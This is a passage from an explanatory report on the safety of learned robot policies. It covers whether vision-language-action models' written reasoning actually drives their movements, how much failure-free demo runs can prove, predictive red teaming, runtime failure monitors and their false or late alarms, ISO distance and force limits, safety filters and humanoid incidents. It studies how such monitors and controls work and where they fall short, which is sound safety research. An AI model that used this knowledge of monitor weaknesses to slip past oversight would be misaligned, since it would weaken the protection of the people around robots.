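Ai and colleagues use the text and pictures to steer the robot, and they measure how well it performs. To find out whether the display would also inform people, developers could save each picture and compare it with the camera image at the end of the step. They should count the matches separately for familiar and unfamiliar tasks, because bystanders need the display most during unfamiliar ones.

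### Does written reasoning control the movement?

Other VLAs write several lines of text before each movement, a practice called chain-of-thought reasoning. The text may list the objects in view, set out a plan, or give the gripper's position. Developers add it mostly to improve performance, although it looks like an explanation.

Ganai, Luo and colleagues, in *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning*, point out that there is "no oracle" to verify whether a thought informs a movement. Their method, R&B-EnCoRe, selects text that helps a model predict what an expert did. For each recorded action A in a context C, the model proposes several pieces of reasoning Z, and the program gives each a weight:

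w(Z) = p(Z, A | C) / q(Z | C, A)

The numerator is the probability that the model writes Z and then outputs the expert's action. The denominator is the probability that it proposes Z when it is given that action. Suppose the model is equally likely to write either of two texts, and equally likely to propose either. It outputs the expert's action 40% of the time after one text and 10% of the time after the other. The program will then choose the more useful text 80% of the time. The researchers train the final model on the chosen texts.

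Models trained this way did better than models that reasoned about everything. Success in handling objects rose by 28%, and in simulated tabletop tasks the text was half as long. The selection kept short descriptions of the next movement. It mostly dropped the longer explanations of why the robot should make that movement because they did little to help predict the action, though they are probably what a puzzled owner would most like to read.

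The weights show that a text helps to predict an expert's action, but not that the finished robot's own movement depends on what it has just written. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) calls the first property functionality and the second faithfulness, and notes that researchers usually test faithfulness only by checking that the text and the action broadly agree. Agreement is weak evidence because the text can match the action even when the policy ignores it. For example, if a robot always picks up the soup tin at a certain table, the text "pick up the soup tin" will be correct every time, whether or not the policy uses it.

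A better test is to change the reasoning text and see whether the action changes. *Fast ECoT* (2025) cuts the reasoning off after each step, forces the model to act, and measures how far the action is from the one it would have produced after the full text. A large difference means that the missing text mattered. The differences were small when the researchers removed all the reasoning, so the reasoning had little effect on what the model did. The researchers suggest that this is because they built the model from OpenVLA, which learned to act without any reasoning.

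*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) found a much stronger effect in another model, DeepThinkVLA. Corrupting the instruction lowered the robot's success rate in simulation. When the researchers kept the corrupted instruction but replaced the reasoning with the text the model had written for the correct instruction, the success rate recovered by 47.8 percentage points. The text clearly influenced the robot's movements, and wrong text could spoil them too. Only language determines the goal in these tasks, and corrupted reasoning did less damage on other tasks.

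How developers train the model may explain part of the difference. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025) reports a test that changed how the robot's actions played out. The success rate fell by 32.0 percentage points for a model that had only learned to imitate reasoning text and by 31.6 for one with no reasoning, so the text seems to have added nothing. The developers therefore also used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the reasoning and the actions together when the task succeeded. The test measured success, so it can't rule out that the imitated text affected individual movements. Still, an owner can't conclude that reasoning text controls her robot just because similar text controls DeepThinkVLA.

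A robot's written plan can control its movement and still mislead a reader about the result. *Do What You Say* (2025) defines a "faithfulness gap" as the mismatch between this plan and the physical outcome of the robot's actions. If the plan is to put a cup on a shelf and the cup slips, the policy may have followed the text perfectly, but a person standing under the shelf will care more about where the cup lands.

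### Explaining before, during or after

If a robot explains a movement beforehand, people have time to step aside, but its policy may change course after the explanation. An explanation during the movement can draw on more recent camera images, though it may come too late. Afterwards, the robot can use its logs to report what it did, but this only helps people the next time.

*A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes methods for robots to explain their actions before and after they act. In one, by Hayes and Shah, the robot fills in sentence templates from its learned policy. In another, a person can reply with a correction such as "do not inspect parts based on size", and the robot temporarily changes its policy to match. This resembles the exchange that Jung recommends, in which people and robots repair misunderstandings as they arise. The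 owner can also test the explanation by checking whether her correction changes the robot's behaviour.

Kwon and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people thought better of a robot if it acknowledged, in words or movements, that it couldn't do something. However, none of the experiments described here gave people the same explanation at different times, so they can't show when an explanation best helps people understand.

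They also didn't give anyone a false explanation, so they don show how one would affect trust. The closest evidence is the man at Robot House who mistook the robot's pauses for extra care and felt safer, but he came up with that explanation himself. Until the robot began to spin, more people might have felt safer if it had displayed "checking that the path is clear" while its route-finding failed.

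### Reassurance or better prediction

An explanation can make people feel better about a robot without helping them predict what it will do. Researchers can tell these effects apart by testing people's predictions, but not by asking for ratings of trust or clarity.

The driving study is a good model because it used new situations and made people choose between specific paths. Its scoring could be better. People rated their confidence from 1 to 7, then gained that many points if they were right and lost that many if they were wrong. Someone with a 60% chance of being right would therefore get the best average score by claiming full confidence.

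Researchers can test whether an explanation helps people predict a robot's actions by asking them for a probability p and scoring it with (p − o)², where o is 1 if the predicted event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and people do best on average by giving their honest probability. Suppose that without an explanation, people say there is a 50% chance that the robot will take the cup, and it takes the cup half the time. Their average score is 0.25. If an explanation raises their estimate to 90% but the robot still takes the cup half the time, their average score worsens to 0.41, because the explanation has made them more confident but less accurate.

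Researchers could test a display by showing one group the robot's real text, a second group no text, and a third group plausible text from a different run. All three groups would watch the start of the same unedited rollout, predict the robot's next step and rate their trust in the robot. If the text from the other run raises trust as much as the real text, the ratings are measuring reassurance. If only the real text improves predictions, people are learning something about the robot from the display.

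The researchers should report the results for unfamiliar scenes separately. If one scene in ten were unfamiliar, a display that was right 95% of the time in familiar scenes and 50% of the time in unfamiliar ones would be right 90.5% of the time overall. An owner who had learned to rely on it in her own kitchen would have little warning that it was wrong half the time when the robot did something new.

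## Can tests and monitors predict what a robot will do outside its training data?

The simplest way to test a robot is to have it repeat a task many times and count the failures. Companies often publish long runs without failures, and simple arithmetic shows how much such a run can prove.

### What a run of successes proves

If a robot fails at a rate p and its trials are independent, its chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the value of p that makes this chance 5%. If the true failure rate were any higher, a run of that length would have included at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this upper limit is roughly

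p ≈ 3/n

In one of several runs that Generalist published, a robot using GEN-1 packed blocks 1,800 times in a row, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.17%. The upper limit is 1.5% for a run of 200 folded boxes and 3.5% for a run of 86 folded T-shirts. A robot that did 1,000 tasks a day and failed at 0.17% of them would fail 1.7 times a day. To show that it spoils fewer than one box in 100,000, a robot would have to fold 300,000 boxes without a failure. At GEN-1's speed of about 12 seconds a box, that would take about 42 days without a break.

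Even these limits are generous, because the company describes the runs as "without intervention", and a robot can fold a box badly and move on to the next one without anybody stepping in. The company separately reports a 99% success rate for folding boxes. At that rate, a robot has only a 13% chance of folding 200 boxes without a failure.

A company can also choose which run to publish. If it recorded ten runs of 200 boxes with this robot, it would have a 76% chance of getting at least one perfect run. The announcement doesn't give how many runs the company recorded. The company may have chosen the tasks as well, since it acknowledges that some tasks it tried fall short of 99%.

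The trials in a long run are also very similar, because the robot works at the same table, in the same light, with the same kind of box. The 1,800 packings provide a lot of evidence about packing blocks at that table, but they test only one setting.

### Changing the conditions

A robot's success in familiar conditions can be a poor predictor of its success elsewhere. In the dish-cleaning tests by Zhang and colleagues, ACT and π0 did almost equally well with familiar objects in their usual places, but only π0 still did well with new objects in new places.

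In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) had a simulated arm grasp one of five objects on request, such as a mug or a Rubik's cube. They increased the variation in the objects' positions in small steps and changed nothing else. At the easiest level, each object stayed within its own 4 by 6 cm region, about as much variation as in LIBERO. At the hardest, the objects could be anywhere in a 35 by 50 cm area. SmolVLA, a small VLA, grasped the requested object in 90% of trials at the easiest level and 2% at the hardest.

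The researchers had also trained the policy on random placements for the hardest test, so these placements were within its training distribution. The result suggests that the policy had scored 90% largely by learning where each object usually stood. More data did not help. In the paper's comparison of dataset sizes, the policy scored 2% with 10,000 demonstrations and 1% with 100,000, although the paper's text gives 2% for 100,000. Each result comes from 100 trials, so a difference of one percentage point is one grasp.

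Emukpere and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the policy choosing the wrong object. But SmolVLA succeeded in only 15% of trials even when there was one object on the table, so it must also have had trouble finding or grasping the object. The larger π0.5 succeeded in 6% of trials with five objects. The researchers had trained only its action expert, so training the whole network might have given a better result.

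Another of their experiments did test unfamiliar situations, using new pairings of familiar objects and regions. Each object appeared in three of five regions during training and in the other two during the test. SmolVLA's success rate fell from 44% to 0%, although it still grasped something in 31% of trials. The 3/n rule also works for successes, so no successes in 100 trials means the true success rate is probably below 3%.

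The wording of a request can matter just as much. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) looked for small wording changes that affected simulated robots. π0.5 turned on a stove every time when told to "switch on the stove" but only 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". It succeeded every time with "fire up the stove" but only 6% of the time with "turn on the stove", which is probably what most people would say. On one task, writing "pepsi" instead of "Pepsi" raised the success rate by 44 percentage points.

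The researchers searched for striking examples and did not correct for the number of comparisons, so they expect about 21 of the 426 phrase pairs they tested on π0.5 to pass their significance test by chance. But chance can't explain a drop from 100% to 2% over 50 trials per phrase.

Testing a robot with only one wording of each instruction may make it look better or worse than it is. On tasks in π0.5's fine-tuning data, convoluted wording cut the success rate from 97% to 47%. On other tasks, the rate fell only from 52% to 48%. Watts and Cui suspect that the instructions hardly affected what the policy did on these unfamiliar tasks, so the smaller drop may not mean that it was more robust there.

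LIBERO-Plus (2025) reached a similar conclusion after testing ten VLAs under changed conditions. Changing the instructions lowered the models' success rates by 14 to 50 percentage points, and much of their apparent robustness came from ignoring the instructions. The LIBERO-PRO robot that made nearly the same movements when given the instruction "xxx" would pass any test of rephrased requests. A fair test also needs requests that should make the robot do something different.

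### Predicting failures from edited pictures

Testing a robot in many real conditions is slow and expensive. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the results of such tests without running them. Red teaming means looking for a system's weaknesses by acting as its opponent.

They started with pictures that a robot's cameras took at the beginning of ordinary runs. An image generator edited these pictures to show a change, such as a blue table or a person standing nearby, and another model discarded edits that didn't match the request. The policy then converted each picture into a list of numbers, as it would when controlling the robot. The researchers compared this list a with a list b from a training picture using

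distance = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The distance is 0 if the lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. A picture's score is its average distance from the closest few training pictures.

The robot succeeded in about 65% of ordinary trials, so the researchers set the threshold to flag about 35% of ordinary pictures. They then predicted that the robot's failure rate in a new condition would equal the share of edited pictures above the threshold. For example, if 80 of 100 pictures with a blue table exceeded it, the predicted success rate would be 20%. The share of flagged pictures might not match the real failure rate, so the researchers checked the predictions in more than 500 trials with a real arm, testing two policies under twelve changes.

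The predictions were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. Majumdar and colleagues consider errors of this size roughly what noise would produce with about 20 trials per condition. But sampling noise alone would produce an average error of at most about 9 points, so it could explain almost all of the 10-point error but only part of the 19-point error.

The method was better at ranking the changes from most to least harmful, with correlations of 0.8 and 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match. It correctly predicted that one policy would cope with a person near the table but not with a small change in the table's height, which cut the policy's success rate from about 65% to 10%. The researchers then collected about 100 extra demonstrations in each of the three conditions predicted to be most harmful. After further training, the robot succeeded two to seven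 times as often in those conditions and also improved under lighting and background colours that the new demonstrations did not include.

Success in these trials meant grasping the object, so a robot could score just as well with a person beside the table and still move its arm too close to that person.

The method also misses anything a camera can't see, such as a heavier object that looks the same. Editing the lighting leaves the shadows unchanged, and the edited pictures from two cameras may show a new object with different shapes. Because the method uses only the start of each run, it can't show errors that build up later. Someone also has to think of each change before the image generator can draw it.

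A learned world model, a network that predicts what the cameras will show after a proposed movement, could simulate a whole run. The policy proposes a movement, the model predicts the next images, and the policy chooses its next movement as if those images came from the cameras. Developers can repeat this thousands of times without risking damage to real objects.

But a world model trained on recordings similar to the policy's may have the same gaps. If almost no recording shows a glass slipping from a gripper, the simulated glass may stay in place when a real one would fall. Small prediction errors can also build up over a run, as a policy's errors do. Developers would need to compare the model's predictions with real trials in conditions its training data did not cover, because a model that is accurate in familiar kitchens may still fail to predict accidents in unfamiliar ones.

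### How a monitor raises an alarm

Tests cannot cover every situation, so developers can also add a runtime monitor, a separate program that tracks the robot as it works and raises an alarm or stops it. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) present a monitor called FAIL-Detect that learns only from successful runs, so nobody has to record every way a robot can fail.

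The monitor first calculates an unfamiliarity score. In the most successful version, a network learns to convert image features and joint positions from successful demonstrations into random-looking numbers clustered around zero. It tends to convert unfamiliar observations into numbers further from zero. The score is the sum of the squares of the numbers, so (0.5, −1, 0.2) scores 1.29 and (3, −2, 1) scores 14.

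The developers then need a threshold, which they can set by conformal prediction. This method uses the scores of earlier successful runs to limit the rate of false alarms. Suppose they record the highest score in each of 19 successful runs and accept false alarms in 10% of successful runs. They use the 18th smallest of the 19 scores as the threshold.

If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The score exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two places, so the probability of a false alarm is 2/20, or 10%. In general, with n earlier runs and an accepted false-alarm rate of α, the threshold is the score in place ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.

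FAIL-Detect raises an alarm as soon as the robot's score exceeds a threshold that changes during the task. A score that is normal while the robot grasps a towel might be a sign of trouble while it is only reaching for one. At each time t, the threshold is μ_t + h_t, where μ_t is the average score of the successful runs at that time and h_t is a margin.

Conformal prediction limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch any particular share of failures. The limit also holds only if the new run comes from the same conditions as the earlier ones, which is usually not the case when a robot is outside its training data.

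### How well do the alarms work?

Xu and colleagues measured the balanced accuracy of a monitor called FAIL-Detect. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that the monitor flags and the share of successes that it doesn't flag. Random guessing gives 50%. FAIL-Detect averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on a real two-armed robot. These averages use whichever of several scores did best in each test, and a user couldn't know in advance which one that would be.

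A balanced accuracy of 76% could mean that the monitor catches 62% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of successes. If a robot did 1,000 tasks and failed at 10 of them, the monitor would raise about 6 correct alarms and 99 false ones, and the robot's owner would probably start ignoring the alarms.

Changed conditions caused far more false alarms. The real robot folded a red towel or wiped up a spill. In the changed versions, the red towel started out crumpled beside a blue spatula, or the robot had to wipe with a green towel after training only with white and grey ones. With thresholds set on familiar runs, most of the scores flagged most of the changed runs, sometimes including nearly all the successful ones.

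The researchers suggest that some of these successes were so slow or jerky that they perhaps deserved an alarm. But if the alarm goes off on nearly every run, the owner can't use it to tell which runs will fail. Thresholds based on successful runs from the changed setting worked better, but someone would have to collect those runs before the monitor was useful there.

The developers of another monitor object to treating every unfamiliar situation as a failure, because a general-purpose robot meets new tasks all the time. *SAFE* (2025) describes how they trained a small network on both successful and failed runs. It reads the internal values of a VLA, and in one version each moment t adds an amount between 0 and 1 to a running score:

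s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

Here e_t stands for the VLA's internal values at time t, g is the small network, and σ maps its output to a value between 0 and 1. The monitor adds less than a millisecond to each prediction.

The researchers tested the monitor on a real arm with 13 tasks. For tasks in its training data, the monitor had an 87% chance of scoring a randomly chosen failed run higher than a randomly chosen successful one. For tasks outside that data, where an owner would most want a warning, the chance was 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. The false alarm rate stayed close to the promised rate in two of five sets of tests and exceeded it in the other three.

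An alarm is most useful if it comes before the failure. FAIL-Detect's alarms came, on average, before a successful run would normally have finished. But in its clearest examples, they came when a gripper lost its hold on an object or the robot dropped a hammer, too late to prevent the drop. In one set of simulations, the monitor in *SAFE* flagged 40% of the failures after just one time step. The robot had hardly moved by then, so the monitor was probably responding to a difficult starting scene. The robot could still use such an alarm to ask for help before it touched anything.

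Other reports of early warnings need careful interpretation. The researchers compared the alarms with the moments when people watching the videos would have stepped in. If the robot froze, those people waited a few seconds to see whether it would recover, so an alarm could come after the freeze but before they would have stepped in. In the examples from the real arm, the alarm came after the arm froze or an object slipped.

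Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, prepared the same kind of monitor for changed conditions. They added clutter or other objects to scenes, reworded instructions, ran the policy again, and used the new runs to train the monitor and set its threshold. On a real arm running π0-FAST, a version of π0, the monitor's score for separating failures from successes rose from 0.55 to 0.67. With π0 itself, it rose from 0.26 to 0.38. These scores are not comparable with the 87% and 64% above, because the researchers calculated them from a limited set of thresholds, and a program that flagged every run would score 0.

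The test runs also included changes that weren't used to prepare the monitor, such as different lighting and new tasks. This makes the improvement more encouraging, but the averages don't show how much of it came from those runs.

Rajaprakash and colleagues also report F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. With π0 on the real arm, their monitor scored 0.54, compared with 0.41 without the extra preparation. A program that flagged every run would have scored 0.73. Such a program scores well on F1 when failures are common, and π0 must have failed in more than half of these runs. A monitor can therefore outperform an earlier one and still be unreliable.

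### Unfamiliar does not mean harmful

Even with a perfect measure of unfamiliarity, an owner could not tell which alarms matter, because the measure contains no information about how much harm an action could cause. GEN-1.5's robot used a banana to sweep a block into a bowl, which is a very unfamiliar action but a harmless one. The same robot might also reach for a falling knife. If both actions get the same unfamiliarity score, a monitor that stops actions above a threshold will either stop both or allow both, wherever the threshold is set.

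| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | Wiping the table | Pushing in a chair while a toddler stands behind it |
| **Unfamiliar** | Sweeping a block with a banana | Reaching for a falling knife near someone's hand |

The owner needs an alarm when the robot is about to make a mistake, but a novelty monitor raises one when the situation is unfamiliar. Mistakes in situations that look familiar are more worrying because the monitor may not raise an alarm. For example, if the robot has pushed in chairs hundreds of times, a small child partly hidden behind one may hardly change the novelty score.

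Raising the monitor's threshold allows more useful improvisation but also more dangerous improvisation, while lowering it makes the robot stop more often to ask for help. The company that sells the robot and the person who has to stand next to it may prefer different thresholds. Conformal prediction can't decide between them, because someone first has to choose the acceptable error rate, α.

Training a monitor on failed runs, as in *SAFE*, removes part of the problem, because the monitor can learn that some unfamiliar situations end well. But it predicts whether the robot will complete its task, not whether the robot will hurt someone in the process.

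### Watching progress or consequences

A monitor can also check whether the robot's successive predictions agree. One such method, STAC, samples 256 possible movements at each step and compares them with the samples from the step before. When Xu and colleagues compared it with FAIL-Detect, STAC took 1.45 seconds per step, against 0.04 seconds for FAIL-Detect's best score. In *SAFE*, a version of STAC with 10 samples was the best method for unseen tasks in one set of simulations and no better than guessing in another. Agreement also doesn't show that the robot has the right goal, because its predictions can be very consistent while it steadily reaches for the wrong cup.

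A monitor could track progress on the task, which is closer to what an owner cares about. Larchenko's team already gave its policy a running estimate of the current stage of the task, and a monitor could raise an alarm if the robot stayed at one stage for too long. It would catch the robot that stood still with an empty gripper, and it would not raise an alarm over the banana as long as the block was getting closer to the bowl. But the robot could make good progress while its elbow pushed a lamp off the table, and a monitor that waits for progress to stop would respond too late to a falling knife.

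To judge whether a movement is harmful, a monitor has to consider its consequences. It could predict them and compare them with a list of unwanted outcomes, such as hitting a person or dropping something sharp. The method in *Do What You Say*, as Watts and Cui describe it, simulates the outcomes of several possible movements and chooses the one that best matches the robot's written plan. Because it only checks for a match with the plan, it would also approve movements that carry out a dangerous plan well. A monitor for harm would compare the same simulated outcomes with the list of unwanted ones.

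Such a monitor would need accurate predictions in unfamiliar situations, where a learned world model is most likely to be wrong. Someone would also have to write the list of hazards, and they may include knives but omit boiling water. Some checks need much less learning. For example, a monitor can use mostly geometry to check whether the arm's planned path over the next half second crosses the place where a person is standing, provided the robot's sensors have located the person correctly.

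An unfamiliarity score could still help here, because it shows when to trust the predicted consequences less. The robot could then slow down instead of stopping. A person would have five times as long to step away from an arm moving at 10 cm per second as from one moving at 50, and the robot could still finish sweeping with the banana.

Testing a monitor that detects harmful consequences will require different labels. *SAFE* counts a run as a failure if the robot doesn't complete the task, so dropping a sponge and dropping a knife on someone's foot would get the same label. A run in which the arm brushes someone's face and then closes the drawer would count as a success. Researchers could label whether the robot completed the task and whether it caused harm, then report how many of the harmful runs the monitor flagged, including those in which the robot did what it was told.

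## How can a robot be judged safe around people when its actions cannot all be listed?

A monitor that detects harmful consequences needs a list of them, and safety engineers have written such lists for factory machines for decades. The standard ISO 12100 sets out the general method, risk assessment.

### Listing harms instead of actions

The engineer first writes down what the machine is for, who will be near it, and how people might misuse it. She lists the hazards at every stage, from installation to cleaning and repair, and estimates how likely and how severe each possible injury is. If a risk is too high, she changes the design. If that isn't enough, she adds guards or automatic stops, and she relies on warnings only for the risks that remain. Then she repeats the estimate, because a guard can create a new hazard.

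Suppose the household robot pushes in a chair three times a day, a child is behind the chair in one push out of 500, and one in 20 of those pushes hurts the child. The robot would then injure a child about once every nine years. If a gentler push hurts a child a tenth as often, that drops to about once every 91 years.

The method works if the engineer knows that the robot pushes chairs. The total risk in her assessment is

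R = Σᵢ pᵢ sᵢ

where pᵢ is how often hazard i causes an injury and sᵢ is how severe the injury is. A movement that nobody thought of has no term in the sum, so the assessment treats its risk as zero. For a learned policy, nobody can write a complete list of movements.

The ways a robot can hurt someone are far fewer than the movements it can make. A robot arm can hit, crush, trap, cut or burn a person, drop something on them, or make them fall. An engineer can limit how hard the arm hits without knowing why it moved, and most protection for robots with learned behaviour relies on limits of this kind.

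People's reactions belong on the list too. ISO 12100 includes misuse that results from "readily predictable human behaviour", and misreading a robot is predictable. Someone who thinks a frozen robot has finished may reach past its gripper. Someone who thinks a robot is attacking may step backwards off a kerb, and someone who thinks it is in trouble may walk over to help. At the library arcade, people put their legs in front of moving benches to see whether the benches would stop.

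### Three robots in the news

Three incidents from 2026 show how little people can tell from watching a robot.

The first happened at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang, in western China. Mint's *Humanoid robot kicks child during public demo in China* describes a video of a Unitree G1, a small humanoid, performing martial arts moves. It spins close to spectators, and its outstretched leg appears to hit a boy, who clutches his stomach and falls. The robot stumbles, recovers and continues. The boy was reportedly not seriously hurt.

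Mint calls the routine choreographed and the cause unclear, and reports no comment from the company. Some social media users thought the robot had miscalculated the spin. According to *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026), engineers believed the robot was functioning "as intended". The program could have worked as intended even if the spectators were standing too close. A routine can also be choreographed whether or not a person starts each move by remote control, and whether or not the program that keeps the robot upright is a learned policy.

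In a similar case in Shaanxi province that March, a robot hit a boy in the face. According to NDTV's *Dancing Robot Slaps Child In Face At Public Show In China* (2026), it continued its programmed routine while handlers pulled it away. A recorded dance includes no response to hitting a child, so an onlooker may mistake the robot's continued dancing for callousness.

The second incident, in Macau, involved no contact. Police told the news agency AFP that a woman was using her phone when she noticed a humanoid robot behind her. CBS News' *Woman hospitalized after being startled by humanoid robot* reports that she was not injured but needed hospital treatment, and that she later went home and did not press charges. In a video, she shouts at the robot and asks why it is bothering her, while it waves its arms. The local man operating it said he was conducting a test.

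Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robot escorted away by police after startling elderly woman in Macau* repeats what the head of the education centre that owned the robot told the South China Morning Post. He said the robot was following programmed instructions under remote supervision and was waiting behind the woman on a narrow pavement when she turned round. He thought its lights might have startled her. His account is plausible, but he had an interest in making the robot sound considerate. Neither report explains the waving. People online joked that the police had arrested the robot, and NDTV wrote that they had detained it, but the police said they did not seize it.

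The third case is a deliberate safety reaction. In September, the American company Agility Robotics introduced Digit 5, a humanoid for warehouses and factories. *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (Pearl, 2026) quotes the company's press release, which says the robot monitors for people and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". Pearl thought the crouch in the company's video looked like deep respect for humanity. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the robot as cowering "in apparent fear". Both writers were joking to some extent, and both knew from the company why the robot sat down, but a visitor to a warehouse might not know the reason.

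None of these reports shows a robot acting outside its training data. The kick came during a choreographed routine, the robot that the woman in Macau met was under human supervision, and the company advertised the crouch as a feature. But a learned policy could produce movements that look just like these, and the person nearby would have to react before anyone could check the cause.

A worker's reaction could also undermine the protection. If she thinks Digit 5 has collapsed, she may hurry over to help, although the robot sat down because people should keep their distance. At Robot House, one participant wanted to check on a robot that had only stopped to calculate a route. A risk assessment for Digit 5 should therefore include the possibility that a worker will walk towards the robot when it sits down.

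### Distance, speed and force

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, ISO's safety standard for industrial robots, includes two methods that don't depend on what a robot is trying to do. One keeps the robot far enough from people to stop in time. In simplified form, the minimum distance is

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C

Here v_h is the speed of the person, v_r is the speed of the robot towards her, T_r is the time the system takes to react, and T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop. B is how far the robot travels while braking, and C is a margin for measurement errors.

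Engineers commonly assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. If an arm moving at 1 metre per second takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake evenly, the person can walk 0.64 metres towards it before it stops. The arm itself travels 0.10 metres while reacting and 0.15 metres while braking. With a margin of 10 cm, the robot has to begin reacting when the person is about a metre away. This calculation doesn't depend on the robot's goal, so it applies equally to an arm fetching a cup and an arm that has drifted off course.

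It does have a term for the person, though. Someone who lunges towards the robot at 3 metres per second covers an extra 56 cm in the same 0.4 seconds, so the one-metre distance is no longer enough. A designer who expects people to rush over when a robot crouches needs to set a larger distance or choose a movement that looks less like a collapse.

The other method allows contact but limits how hard it can be. If the body part behaves like a spring of stiffness k, the highest safe speed is roughly

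v = F / √(μk)

where F is the largest acceptable force and μ combines the moving masses of the robot and the person: 1/μ = 1/m_robot + 1/m_person. Suppose that F is 280 newtons for a brief blow to the chest, k is 25,000 newtons per metre, the person's effective mass is 40 kg and the arm's is 10 kg. Then μ is 8 kg, and the arm may move at 0.63 metres per second. If the arm picks up something that doubles its effective mass, the limit falls to about 0.49.

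The force limits in industrial standards are for adult workers, so a blow within those limits may not be safe for a small boy in a crowd. An arm that meets the limits may also be unsafe if it carries a blade at the same speed. Under ISO 10218, engineers therefore assess the whole application, including the tool and the workpiece, instead of certifying an arm as safe for every use.

### Overriding an unsafe command

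A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors. It passes a safe command on unchanged and otherwise replaces it with a similar command that is safe. One common version solves this problem many times a second:

minimise ‖u − u_π‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

The policy outputs the command u_π, and the filter sends u. The safety margin h might be the distance to the nearest person minus half a metre. The constraint limits how fast the margin may shrink, and α sets how strict the limit is.

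If α is 1 per second and a person is standing still 1.5 metres away, h is 1 metre and the arm may approach at up to 1 metre per second. At 0.75 metres it may approach at up to 0.25 metres per second, and at 0.5 metres it must stop approaching. The same limit applies whether the policy is copying a habit, reaching for the wrong cup or twitching at random.

The guarantee holds only if the robot can carry out the command. A heavy arm cannot slow down instantly, and a robot between two people may be unable to move away from one without approaching the other. An intervention can also leave the policy in a situation that its training data didn't cover. If the filter stops an arm halfway to the dishwasher, the policy may keep pushing the arm towards it or freeze, and the owner will see the robot hesitate for no visible reason.

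Engineers prefer to run the most important protection on separate hardware. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes adding a safety controller to an earlier version of its Digit robot. The controller is a small industrial computer that can intervene if the main control system has a bug or makes a bad decision, and it works without any information about how the policy works.

It does need to know where people are, and for Digit 5 that information comes partly from AI. Agility Robotics says the robot detects people using an onboard NVIDIA computer, and argues that developers should measure how often these AI models fail and keep checking them after installation. Continued checks matter because a new uniform or a cloud of steam could make people harder to detect.

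Across a large fleet of robots, even a very good detector will miss some people. If 150 robots each meet a person 100 times a day and the detector misses one encounter in 10,000, the fleet will average 1.5 misses a day. Adding a second sensor that misses one in 1,000 would reduce this to about one every two years, but only if its misses are unrelated to those of the first.

### Why an emergency stop can knock a robot over

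Cutting the power is usually a good emergency response for a machine bolted to the floor. But a two-legged robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints, so without power its knees may fold or its whole body may topple.

The fall can be more dangerous than the movement that caused the stop. If a rigid pole of length L topples from upright, its top hits the floor at √(3gL), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a pole 1.3 metres tall, about the height of a small humanoid, that is 6.2 metres per second, ten times the speed limit for the arm in the chest example. A real robot would probably crumple and land more slowly, but the G1 weighs about 35 kg and could fall on a child.

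Agility Robotics had this problem with one version of Digit, which had its safety controller outside the robot and fell if communication failed. The company then put a controller on board and added a category 1 stop. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that this stop keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to rest without falling. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once.

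A category 1 stop takes longer, and the robot has to keep its balance throughout. If a broken motor or a faulty balance program caused the emergency, the controlled stop may fail too. Sitting down early probably helps, because a robot that is already low has less far to fall. The person who sees Digit 5 crouch may therefore be watching it lower itself so that losing power would do less damage.

Earlier versions of Agility's humanoid robot, Digit, worked behind barriers. Daniel Diez, a senior Agility executive, gives the commercial reason for removing them in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. He says a warehouse can't put walls around each of 150 robots. The article also notes that legged humanoids are less predictable than similar robots on wheels, and riskier near people.

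The company reports more than 65,000 hours of operation, but that record cannot show whether the barriers are still necessary. Even if nobody was hurt, the true rate could be as high as about one injury every 21,700 hours, by the 3/n rule. With 150 robots each working 2,000 hours a year, that would be up to 14 injuries a year. Most of the hours also presumably came from earlier models working behind barriers, so they reveal little about how safe Digit 5 is without barriers.

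Agility Robotics calls its new goal "cooperative safety", meaning the robot can share a space with people at a safe distance. Homes are harder, because people there touch things, trip over them and put babies on the floor. Agility Robotics' *Humanoid Robots* quotes an unnamed expert who says no robot will enter the home until someone can prove it won't fall on a baby.

### Handing a child a knife, slowly

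Suppose a robot picks up a kitchen knife, moves it at 10 cm per second and holds it out to a four-year-old, handle first. The arm stays below its speed and force limits and never touches the child. If the filter allows the robot to hand objects to people, nothing in this motion would trigger it. The handover is still dangerous because a knife is sharp and a young child may misuse it.

Researchers use the term semantic safety for safety that depends on the meaning of a situation. A robot could be unsafe in this sense if it put a plastic bowl on a hot stove, mixed two cleaning products or left a bag over a sleeping baby's face. Someone could write a rule against each of these, but a list of rules could not cover every case, just as a list of actions could not.

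Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, released in 2025, tests whether AI models recognise such dangers. Its questions are based on hospital injury reports and on pictures altered to make a scene hazardous. The researchers also gave models a "constitution", a set of written rules about what a robot should do, and compared the models' judgements with people's. Agreement was highest, at 84.3%, when the models used rules that a program had written and revised. It was lower with human-written rules and with no rules.

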